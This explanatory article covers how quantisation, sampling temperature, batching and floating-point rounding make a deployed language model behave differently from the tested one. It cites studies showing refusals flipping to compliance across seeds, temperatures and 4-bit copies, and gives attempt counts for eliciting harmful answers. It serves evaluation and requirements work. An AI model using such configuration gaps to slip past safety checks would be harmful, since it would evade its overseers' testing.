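# How quantisation and sampling make deployed AI models differ from tested ones, and whether requirements account for it

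## Why a model can behave differently in a test and in use

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, whose values are set in training. Its behaviour also depends on its configuration, which is everything else that determines how it runs: how many bits each weight takes up (number format), how the software picks a word from the model's output (sampling settings), which software and hardware do the arithmetic, and how many requests a server handles at once (batching).

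Evaluators test a model in one configuration, the tested configuration. People use it in the deployed configuration, which may differ. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) writes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model a developer evaluated, often made by a third party with a single command. Kaya adds that people tend to check that such a copy is still capable but assume, without checking, that it still refuses as the original did. Prompts, tools and input data can also differ between test and use, but the cases below concern numerical and sampling differences.

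### From prompt to token

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model processes the whole sequence and returns one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit marks a likelier next token. A function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. In the version that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give, *u* is a token's logit and *T* is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set:

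*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / *T*)

The software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A 500-word reply takes several hundred such rounds. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different draw near the start can change the rest of the reply.

Dividing by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and piles probability onto the leading tokens. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, with no draw at all. Engineers also call it temperature zero, because the top token's probability approaches 1 as *T* approaches 0. (The formula breaks down at exactly zero, so software has to treat that setting as a special case.)

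Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p after they saw two problems with text from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Searching for the most probable continuation produced text stuck in loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, which they traced to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. A fixed *k* did not solve the problem, because hundreds of next words are reasonable in some contexts and only one or two in others. A developer can therefore have good reason to deploy a model with settings other than the ones that make a test easy to repeat.

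A seed is the starting number for the random-number generator used for the draws, and the same seed should reproduce the same draws. A batch is the group of requests that a server computes together. Batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore the last digits of a logit, even though a reply should not depend on it.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, describe two usual ways to test a model: a single greedy run, or random sampling at a non-zero temperature, averaged over several runs. Whether either resembles the deployed service depends on the service's settings, which may be defaults that nobody chose deliberately. When a request omits a setting, the serving program supplies a default, and the source of that default varies. *Sampling Parameters*, from the documentation for nm-vllm, a build of the serving program vLLM, lists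 a default temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0, no top-k and no seed, so a request that specifies none of these samples from the model's full distribution. Software from Modular takes missing settings from the model's own generation file or from the program's defaults. Two programs can therefore sample differently even with the same weights and the same request.

Some services don't let users set sampling parameters. According to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and the service ignores any values set in a request. A test script that sets the temperature to zero would presumably still run, and its author might never learn that the setting had no effect.

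An invented example illustrates how much sampling settings can change a refusal rate. Suppose only two tokens can come next, one that opens a refusal and one that opens compliance with a harmful request, and the refusing token's logit is higher by 3.

| Illustration: sampling setting | Chance of complying |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| Temperature 1 | 4.7% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 11.9% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0% |

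At temperature 1, the chance of complying is 1 / (1 + e³), or 4.7%. At temperature 1.5, the effective gap shrinks from 3 to 2, and the chance rises to 1 / (1 + e²), or 11.9%. With top-p at 0.9, only the refusing token can be sampled, because its 95.3% probability already exceeds the threshold. All four rows use the same weights. An evaluator using greedy decoding could send the prompt 1,000 times and record no failure, while a service sampling at temperature 1 would comply about 47 times in 1,000.

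The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p also matters. With temperature 1.5 and top-p 0.9, applying temperature first gives the refusing token a probability of 88.1%, so both tokens survive the top-p cut and the chance of complying is 11.9%. Making the cut first removes the complying token, which reduces that chance to zero. These percentages don't predict how an actual system would behave, because no real model has a vocabulary of only two tokens.

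### Number formats and rounding

Sampling settings act on the logits after the model has computed them, whereas the number format affects the values the model computes. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fraction (the mantissa). The exponent determines the range of values a format can represent, and the fraction determines how precisely it can represent them. Integer formats store only whole numbers and need a separate multiplier to represent other values.

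| Format | Bits | Kind | Next number above 1, or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | floating point, 23 fraction bits | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | floating point, 10 fraction bits | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | floating point, 7 fraction bits | 1.0078 |
| INT8 | 8 | integer | −128 to 127 |
| INT4 | 4 | integer | −8 to 7 |

BF16 is less precise than FP16 but covers a wider range of magnitudes, about the same as FP32. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the precision lost in 16-bit formats with the value 1.00012, which FP32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004 and both FP16 and BF16 round to 1.

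Quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, by rounding them to a coarse grid. Full precision is the format, usually 16-bit, in which developers released or tested the model before quantisation. The reason to quantise a model is to cut the cost of running it. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *AWQ* that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes in FP16, while Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per weight, the model would take up 87.5 gigabytes before overheads. Quantisation also speeds up text generation. Jokar (2026) explains in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that at typical workloads the hardware spends most of its time reading weights from memory, once for every new token, so it generates text faster when there are fewer bytes to read.

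The basic method is round-to-nearest. In the form that Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set out for signed integers of *b* bits, the software divides a weight *w* by a scale *s*, rounds to the nearest whole number and clamps the result to the range of the format. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored integer by the scale again:

*q* = clamp(round(*w* / *s*), −2ᵇ⁻¹, 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1), then *ŵ* = *s* × *q*

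With a scale of 0.10, a weight of 0.37 gives a quotient of 3.7, which the software stores as 4 and reads back as 0.40. Every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 also comes back as 0.40, and the file doesn't record the original value. For weights within the format's range, the error never exceeds half the scale, here 0.05. The error can be larger for weights outside that range. In INT4 with the same scale, a weight of 0.90 would be stored as 7, the upper limit, and come back as 0.70.

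Storing a separate scale for every weight would cancel the saving, so groups of weights, typically 32 to 128, share one. The usual rule sets the scale so that the largest weight in the group just fits. At four bits, according to Jokar, this means dividing that weight's magnitude by 7. A largest weight of 0.70 gives the scale of 0.10 above. Adding a single weight of 3.50 to that group raises the scale to 0.50. The weight of 0.37 then becomes 0.50, and every weight smaller than 0.25 in magnitude becomes zero. Jokar calls the ratio between a group's peak and its typical value the crest factor and treats it as the main source of difficulty at four bits. Smaller groups limit how many weights an outlier affects, but they need more scales. In Kaya's builds, groups of 64 used 4.50 bits per weight in total and groups of 32 used 5.00.

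The term "4-bit" doesn't fully specify how a model's weights are rounded. Lin and colleagues define the scale as the largest weight divided by 8, while Jokar divides by 7. If the largest weight is 0.70, dividing by 7 gives a scale of 0.10 and rounds a weight of 0.37 to 0.40, while dividing by 8 gives a scale of 0.0875 and rounds it to 0.35. Two programs could therefore produce valid 4-bit copies of the same model in which most of the weights differ.

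Round-to-nearest uses only the weights, while calibrated methods also run sample text through the model. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error so far. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) finds the weights that multiply the largest intermediate values and scales them up before rounding, which reduces their relative error.

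The choice of method can matter a great deal. Lin and colleagues report the perplexity of a 3-bit copy of Meta's OPT-6.7B, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. It was 23.54 with round-to-nearest and 11.39 with AWQ, against 10.86 for the 16-bit original. The sample text is also part of the configuration. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its sample too closely and lose quality on other kinds of text, though they were promoting a rival method.

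Weight-only quantisation rounds the stored weights and leaves the rest of the computation at higher precision. Activation quantisation rounds the intermediate values that pass between layers, which lets a chip multiply two low-precision numbers directly. Cache quantisation rounds the results for earlier tokens, which the server stores to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, this cache can take up more memory than the weights. Jokar writes W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, W4A4 when both are 4-bit, and W4A4KV4 when the cache is 4-bit too.

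For a single product of a weight *w* and an activation *x*, with rounding errors *e* and *f*, the total error is

(*w* + *e*)(*x* + *f*) − *wx* = *ex* + *wf* + *ef*

Quantising only the weights leaves just the first term. Quantising the activations as well adds the other two, and each logit is computed through a long chain of sums of such products.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a developers' report on a family of open models, compares three copies of a 375-billion-parameter model that have the same 4-bit weights but different activation formats. The mean score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and by 0.07 with 8-bit activations, and rose by 0.75 with 16-bit activations. The developers attribute the loss to rounding the activations, but they released the 4-bit-activation copy anyway because it runs faster. Rounding the weights gives no obvious reason for a gain of 0.75,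 so some of these differences, including the loss, may be noise. The developers also publish versions for other software under the same model name, including a "4-bit" release for Apple chips that keeps some parts at 8 bits and others at 16.

Full precision does not always mean 16 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the model's expert layers, which take up much of its memory, to four bits during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to the rounding. The 4-bit format is therefore the original for those layers, and a test in 16 bits would depart from it.

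### When two tokens nearly tie

A rounding error changes a greedy choice only if it is large enough to close the gap between the top two logits, so when the gap is narrow, even a tiny error can change the choice.

For example, again with invented numbers, suppose "refuse" scores 2.10 and "comply" 2.00 at full precision, so greedy decoding refuses. Quantisation then shifts each score by at most 0.08, to 2.02 and 2.06, and greedy decoding complies. At temperature 1, with only these two options, the same shift raises the chance of complying from 47.5% to 51.0%. Evaluators choose greedy decoding for its stability, but on this prompt it turns a change of 3.5 percentage points into a complete reversal.

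Yuan and colleagues report such a near tie in two greedy runs on the same question, both in BF16 with the same weights. In one run, the word "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that word. The team found that the gap between the top two tokens is often very small in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so pass through many such points.

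Refusals may be especially vulnerable to changed tokens. Earlier research that Kaya cites finds that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, so one changed token there can decide whether the model refuses or complies. Replies can change in either direction, so a quantised model does not necessarily refuse less often overall, and an evaluator who looks at a single changed reply could mistake it for a trend. Shift is the change in an average rate, such as the refusal rate, between two configurations. Churn is the share of individual prompts whose result changes, even if the average does not. If ten prompts in a hundred go from refusal to compliance and ten others do the reverse, the shift is zero and the churn is 20%. An evaluator who compares only averages would miss all twenty changed replies. Kaya's measurements include copies with marked churn and almost no shift.

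### What a requirement has to name

Suppose a developer tests the two-token model with greedy decoding, sees no compliance, and deploys it at temperature 1, where the compliance rate is 4.7%. Whether this is a failure depends on the requirement, which is a written, checkable statement of what the system must do and under which conditions. "The assistant shall refuse harmful requests" omits the conditions, so the greedy result seems to satisfy it. A fuller version might read: "With 4-bit weights in groups of 64, at temperature 1 and top-p 1, the assistant shall comply with no more than 1% of the prompts in the agreed test set." The deployed model fails this requirement, and the greedy result is not evidence that it passes, because that test used a different configuration.

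A requirements review examines whether the requirements, and the evidence offered for them, suit the intended use. When the evidence comes from a configuration that users will not encounter, it depends on the claim that results from the tested configuration hold for the deployed one. This is called a representativeness claim. A developer who publishes a refusal rate measured at 16 bits and relies on it to ship a 4-bit copy is making this claim, even if nobody has written it down. The claim can also be wrong in a harmless direction. For example, tests of the two-token model at temperature 1 would overstate the failures of a service that uses top-p 0.9.

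The evidence a reviewer could ask for depends on what changed. Changing the temperature or top-p does not change the logits for a given text, so an evaluator who has saved them can calculate the new probability of the first token without running the model again. Later tokens are harder because each depends on the tokens sampled before it. Quantisation does change the logits, and no simple formula predicts the new ones, so someone has to run the quantised copy on the same prompts and compare the results.

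The nine cases below come from language-model experiments, serving faults, an avionics project, safety-case guidance and regulation. For each, we ask what differed between test and use, how much behaviour changed, and whether any written requirement mentioned the difference.

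## Different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different replies at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported a test of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The lab sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

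The 1,000 replies came in 80 versions, even though every request used the same weights, prompt and sampling settings. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 replies can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so most of the variation arose later in the text. Both birthplaces are correct, and nothing in this example did any harm.

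### How other people's requests change a reply

The explanation starts with floating-point addition, which is not associative: (*a* + *b*) + *c* does not always equal *a* + (*b* + *c*). A computer rounds the result of every addition, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers.

Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each small number is less than half the gap. In FP32 both orders give the same total for these three numbers, although the order matters for others.

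Computing a logit takes a great many sums, often with thousands of terms each. The chip computes them with kernels, which are small programs for single operations such as multiplying two matrices. With a large batch, there is enough work for each of the chip's cores to compute whole sums. With a small batch, many cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and then add up the partial totals. This is faster, but it groups the terms differently, which can change the last digits of the result. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

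A model's output can depend on the other requests in the batch as well as on the batch size. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) kept the batch size fixed and changed only the other requests. With ordinary batching, a pair of runs gave the same token sequence only 52.6% of the time. The software had padded every prompt to the length of the longest one in the batch, so adding a longer prompt changed the shape of the whole computation.

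Most of these rounding differences do not change the output, because the top token's logit is usually well above the next one's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in generated text. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but at about 1% of positions it was below 0.1. At that rate, a 1,000-token reply would contain about ten near ties.

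One changed token can change the rest of the reply. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then repeated them on a server receiving six requests a second. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

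### Quiet servers and busy servers

An operator can repeat random sampling by fixing the seed, but this does not stop answers from varying at temperature zero, because greedy decoding makes no random draws.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that users get different answers to the same prompt because the other requests sent to the server vary. It says a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same replies. A common explanation is that the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the software adds their results as they arrive. The lab says this is mostly wrong, because the kernels that models normally use to generate text do not add results in order of arrival. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, it got identical bits each time.

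Qi and colleagues, however, got more than one reply when they ran one prompt by itself several times on an Nvidia H100 GPU. At step 280, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change BF16 can represent at that size, and this reversed the order of two competing tokens. The variation disappeared when the team switched off the default software for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones.

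An evaluator who sends prompts one at a time to an otherwise idle server will usually get the same reply on every repeat. This doesn't show that the system is deterministic, because it only tests a batch size of one. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested higher loads in *Detent*. They gave two models the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark, using greedy decoding and SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. They sent the problems 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once.

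| Change across the three loads | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with different text | 790 (59.9%) | 484 (36.7%) |
| Problems with a different final answer | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Range of accuracy | 93.7% to 94.0% | 94.6% to 94.9% |

Accuracy shifted by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to matter for most purposes. The share of final answers that changed was several times larger. A test on a quiet server would have been good enough for measuring how well the model does arithmetic, but less useful for predicting what the system will do with a particular request.

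The difference matters more when a model's output triggers an action. Qi and colleagues tested 188 queries in which a model has to call a software function, and changing the shape of the batch altered the call for two of them. Number formats can make the problem worse. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* that rearranging a batch changed up to 6.4% of small models' choices at 8 bits. In some models, this changed more choices than quantisation did.

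### Different chips and number formats

Rounding depends on the hardware as well as the batch. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

The table gives their results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Each figure is a standard deviation across the twelve set-ups. For length, the team calculated the standard deviation for each problem, then took the average. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models.

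| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 9,190 | 5,990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 9,349 | 7,822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 119 | 50 |

In FP32, all these figures were zero. The 9.15 points is a standard deviation, which measures typical distance from the mean, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups must have been larger, although the figure is often quoted as the most that accuracy can vary. The benchmark is also so small that one problem is worth 3.33 points, which makes 9.15 points fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Its text was much less stable than its score.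 In BF16, more than 90% of the MATH500 replies diverged somewhere across the set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Averaging over random samples gives a steadier score but makes the effect of rounding harder to isolate. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was tested on AIME'24 in BF16 at temperature 0.7, its average accuracy had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 points with 64. The researchers attribute this variation largely to limited precision. That seems doubtful, because the corresponding FP32 figures were 1.2 and 0.7, and rounding errors in FP32 are tiny. Random sampling probably accounts for much of the spread in both formats.

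Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on three generations of Nvidia GPU, with three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. On a single GPU, differences in how the software grouped requests changed up to 25% of replies. The team also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. Llama-3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so a test that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt. Before the team held the date constant, this produced apparent differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts.

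Computing in FP32 makes changed tokens rare but doesn't rule them out. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of positions with a near tie falls roughly in proportion to the size of the gap. Reducing rounding noise tenfold therefore reduces changed tokens about tenfold, but no level of precision eliminates them. Yuan and colleagues say that FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast reduced the share of problems that differed between GPUs to 0.51% or less.

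### What deterministic output costs

Thinking Machines Lab kept the same precision and instead wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. For matrix multiplication, this means using one kernel configuration for every batch size, even when another would be faster. Attention is harder because it involves long sums over all the earlier tokens, and the software often has to split these sums between cores. The lab fixed the size of each piece, so 1,000 earlier tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

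The lab's matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard version of vLLM finished in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, which is 62% longer than the standard version.

Serving software soon adopted the method. SGLang added a deterministic mode the same month, which operators turn on with one option when starting the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced the mode, reports that 50 trials of one test produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The slowdown averaged 34% with the two faster attention options, and LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The release also lets users attach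 a seed to each request, which makes replies repeatable at temperatures above zero too. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode as well.

Later measurements found larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues had a server generating 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. Qi and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time per batch. Xin and colleagues report that the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, though the most extreme slowdowns came from servers whose queues kept growing. All three teams were comparing these modes with their own alternatives, so they had some interest in reporting large slowdowns.

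Three alternative methods suggest that much of the slowdown from making replies repeatable is avoidable. Gond and colleagues generate text at normal speed. Only for requests that need a repeatable reply, they then recheck the text in groups of fixed size and redo any tokens that don't match. Qi and colleagues fix the batch size and the space that each prompt occupies, which made vLLM 5% to 7% slower. Xin and colleagues fix only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel, and report that this took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard method.

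However, the guarantees from Qi and colleagues and from Xin and colleagues apply only within a single deployment, so a different type or number of GPUs can still change the text. Cooper and colleagues got identical results across three types of GPU for the model's matrix multiplications, but not for attention, and the result for one problem in their tests still differed.

### What a requirement can ask for

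No written requirement covered the Feynman experiment. Even if one had required the assistant to give consistent replies at temperature zero, the developer could have used that setting and still got 80 different replies. Temperature zero doesn't fix the logits, which also depend on the chip, the kernels and the batch.

One solution is to require bit-identical output, as in avionics, and accept the drawbacks. The requirement might read: "On four H100 GPUs, with the named software version in deterministic mode, the same request shall return the same tokens regardless of what else the server is processing." Xin and colleagues show how to test this. They run a request in a reference batch, then change the other requests, its position in the batch or the amount of its prompt already in the cache, and compare the exact probabilities of the first 16 tokens. The comparison can reveal a change in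 the arithmetic even when the text stays the same.

Bit-identical output is useful when an auditor has to replay a recorded request, or when a developer needs to know whether an update caused a change. It doesn't make the replies better; in the GSM8K tests, deterministic modes were about as accurate as the standard one. A developer who tests in deterministic mode but runs the service in standard mode is also testing a different configuration from the one users get. The test would produce one Feynman reply and miss the other versions that users might receive.

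The other solution is to state how much variation is acceptable and measure it. For example, a requirement could read, "At loads of 8, 64 and 1,319 simultaneous requests, the system shall answer at least 93% of the test problems correctly, and no more than 2% of final answers shall differ between loads." On the figures from Xin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B would meet this requirement, with 1.2% of answers changed. Qwen3-30B-A3B would fail, with 2.5% changed, although its accuracy is above 93% at every load.

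For rare but serious failures, the requirement also needs to set the number of repeats. Suppose the 8 replies in 1,000 that said "New York City" had instead complied with a harmful request. If each repeat had an independent 0.8% chance of complying, an evaluator who sent the prompt 20 times would have an 85% chance of seeing no failure (0.992²⁰ ≈ 0.85). The evaluator would need 373 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would have to send them under realistic traffic, because on an idle server all 373 replies would probably be the same.

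## Refusals that change with the temperature and the random seed

At any temperature above zero, a service samples tokens at random, so its replies vary even when its arithmetic doesn't. Safety tests often judge a model on one reply to each harmful prompt, and the temperature for that reply differs between tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists published benchmarks that used 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much of a model's behaviour a single reply can miss.

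### Twenty replies to each prompt

Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights each. The requests came from two public collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Larsen turned off top-p and top-k, so above temperature zero the models sampled from their full distributions. A separate language model judged whether each of the 70,080 replies was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

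Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's replies that received the most common label. If *R*, *P* and *C* are the numbers of refusals, partial answers and full answers among *N* replies, then

SSI = max(*R*, *P*, *C*) / *N*

One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, which gives an index of 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agree. The index measures consistency, not safety, so 20 full answers to a harmful request would score a perfect 1. A prompt with 17 refusals and 3 full answers would score 0.85 and count as stable, although the model helped 15% of the time.

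For Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3% of prompts were unstable and 32% received more than one label when Llama 3.1 70B, a model from the same family, judged the replies. These figures fell to 10.4% and 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled the same replies. Across all four models, between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable according to Haiku's labels.

The next table shows the flip rate, the share of prompts whose five replies did not all receive the same label. It uses the Haiku labels, and the temperature is fixed so only the seed varies.

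| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

More seeds could only have raised these rates, because a sixth reply can reveal a flip but can't undo one.

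The flips at temperature zero have two sources. First, rounding and batching make greedy replies vary, and Qwen 2.5 gave the same text under all five seeds for only 17.6% of prompts. Second, the judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels could vary even for identical replies. This happened in 9 of the 154 cases where Qwen 2.5's five replies matched exactly, so at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge's configuration.

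Much of the instability came from copyright requests. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. A developer worried about copyright or self-harm would therefore learn little from the overall average. Some flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. Across the four models and all 20 settings, 24.9% of prompts flipped, or 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals.

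### What one reply per prompt can miss

Larsen then treated the most common of the 20 labels as the correct one and checked how often a single reply, picked at random, agreed with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, it agreed 92.5% of the time, so a test with one reply per prompt would misclassify about 7.5% of the prompts. When Larsen fixed the temperature and used the majority of five replies as the standard, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

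That is sound advice for finding out what a model usually does, but a majority label hides occasional failures. If a model refuses 17 times and complies 3 times, the majority label is "refusal", and a test that catches one of the compliances is counted as wrong, even though those three replies are the ones that matter to someone who wants the harmful answer.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts such a person would need. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 (13%) produced at least one full answer, and the median expected number of attempts for those was two. The estimate excludes the other 87%, which may be safe or may fail too rarely for 20 replies to show it.

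### Does a higher temperature weaken refusals?

Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1. The average across all temperatures was roughly 6%, calculated from the other figures in the paper. This is surprising because raising the temperature should make a model that usually refuses more likely to pick a complying token. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent text at temperature 1 and failed to engage with the request. The judge had no label for gibberish, so it would probably have labelled text that gave no real help as a refusal.

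This can happen at higher temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored incoherent replies separately. With Llama-3.1-8B at its default top-p of 0.9, the paper's detector flagged 70.5% of replies as incoherent at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. An evaluator who counted gibberish as safe would have rated the model almost perfectly safe at temperature 2. Chat models normally still write readable text at temperature 1, so incoherence seems less likely to explain all of Larsen's drop.

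Average compliance could also fall without any gibberish, because raising the temperature pulls every choice towards even odds, so a model that leans towards complying with a prompt will refuse it more often. Suppose 100 prompts each come down to a choice between two tokens. Refusal leads by 5 logits on 90 of them, and compliance leads by 1 on the other 10. With greedy decoding, the model complies with 10% of the prompts. At temperature 1, the 90 prompts each have a 0.7% chance of compliance and the 10 each have a 73.1% chance, so the average falls to 7.9%. If refusal led by only 3 logits on the 90 prompts, the average would rise to 11.6%. In both cases, the model now has some chance of complying with each of the 90 prompts it always refused under greedy decoding. Larsen's copyright requests, which the model answered in full 45.9% of the time, could have lowered the average in this way.

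Howard and colleagues looked only at prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding. They took 2,650 prompts from three collections, drew ten replies to each at three temperatures, and counted how many of the refused prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

| Refused prompts with a non-refusal in ten replies | Temperature 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
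| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The rate rose with temperature in all seven models, but the choice of prompts almost guarantees a loss. The measure includes only prompts that started as refusals, so it leaves out any that moved from compliance to refusal. A lost refusal is also not always a harmful answer, because about half of the prompts in the collections were harmless and the models had refused some of those too.

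Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary question-and-answer data, then gave them 440 unsafe instructions at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The Llama-based models always complied more often, on average, at 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. The two models differ in both size and family, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. The team trained five copies of each model, changing only the random seed used in training. The copies' results overlapped so much that someone testing a single copy might have concluded the opposite about Llama. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed moved the compliance rate from 73% to 82%.

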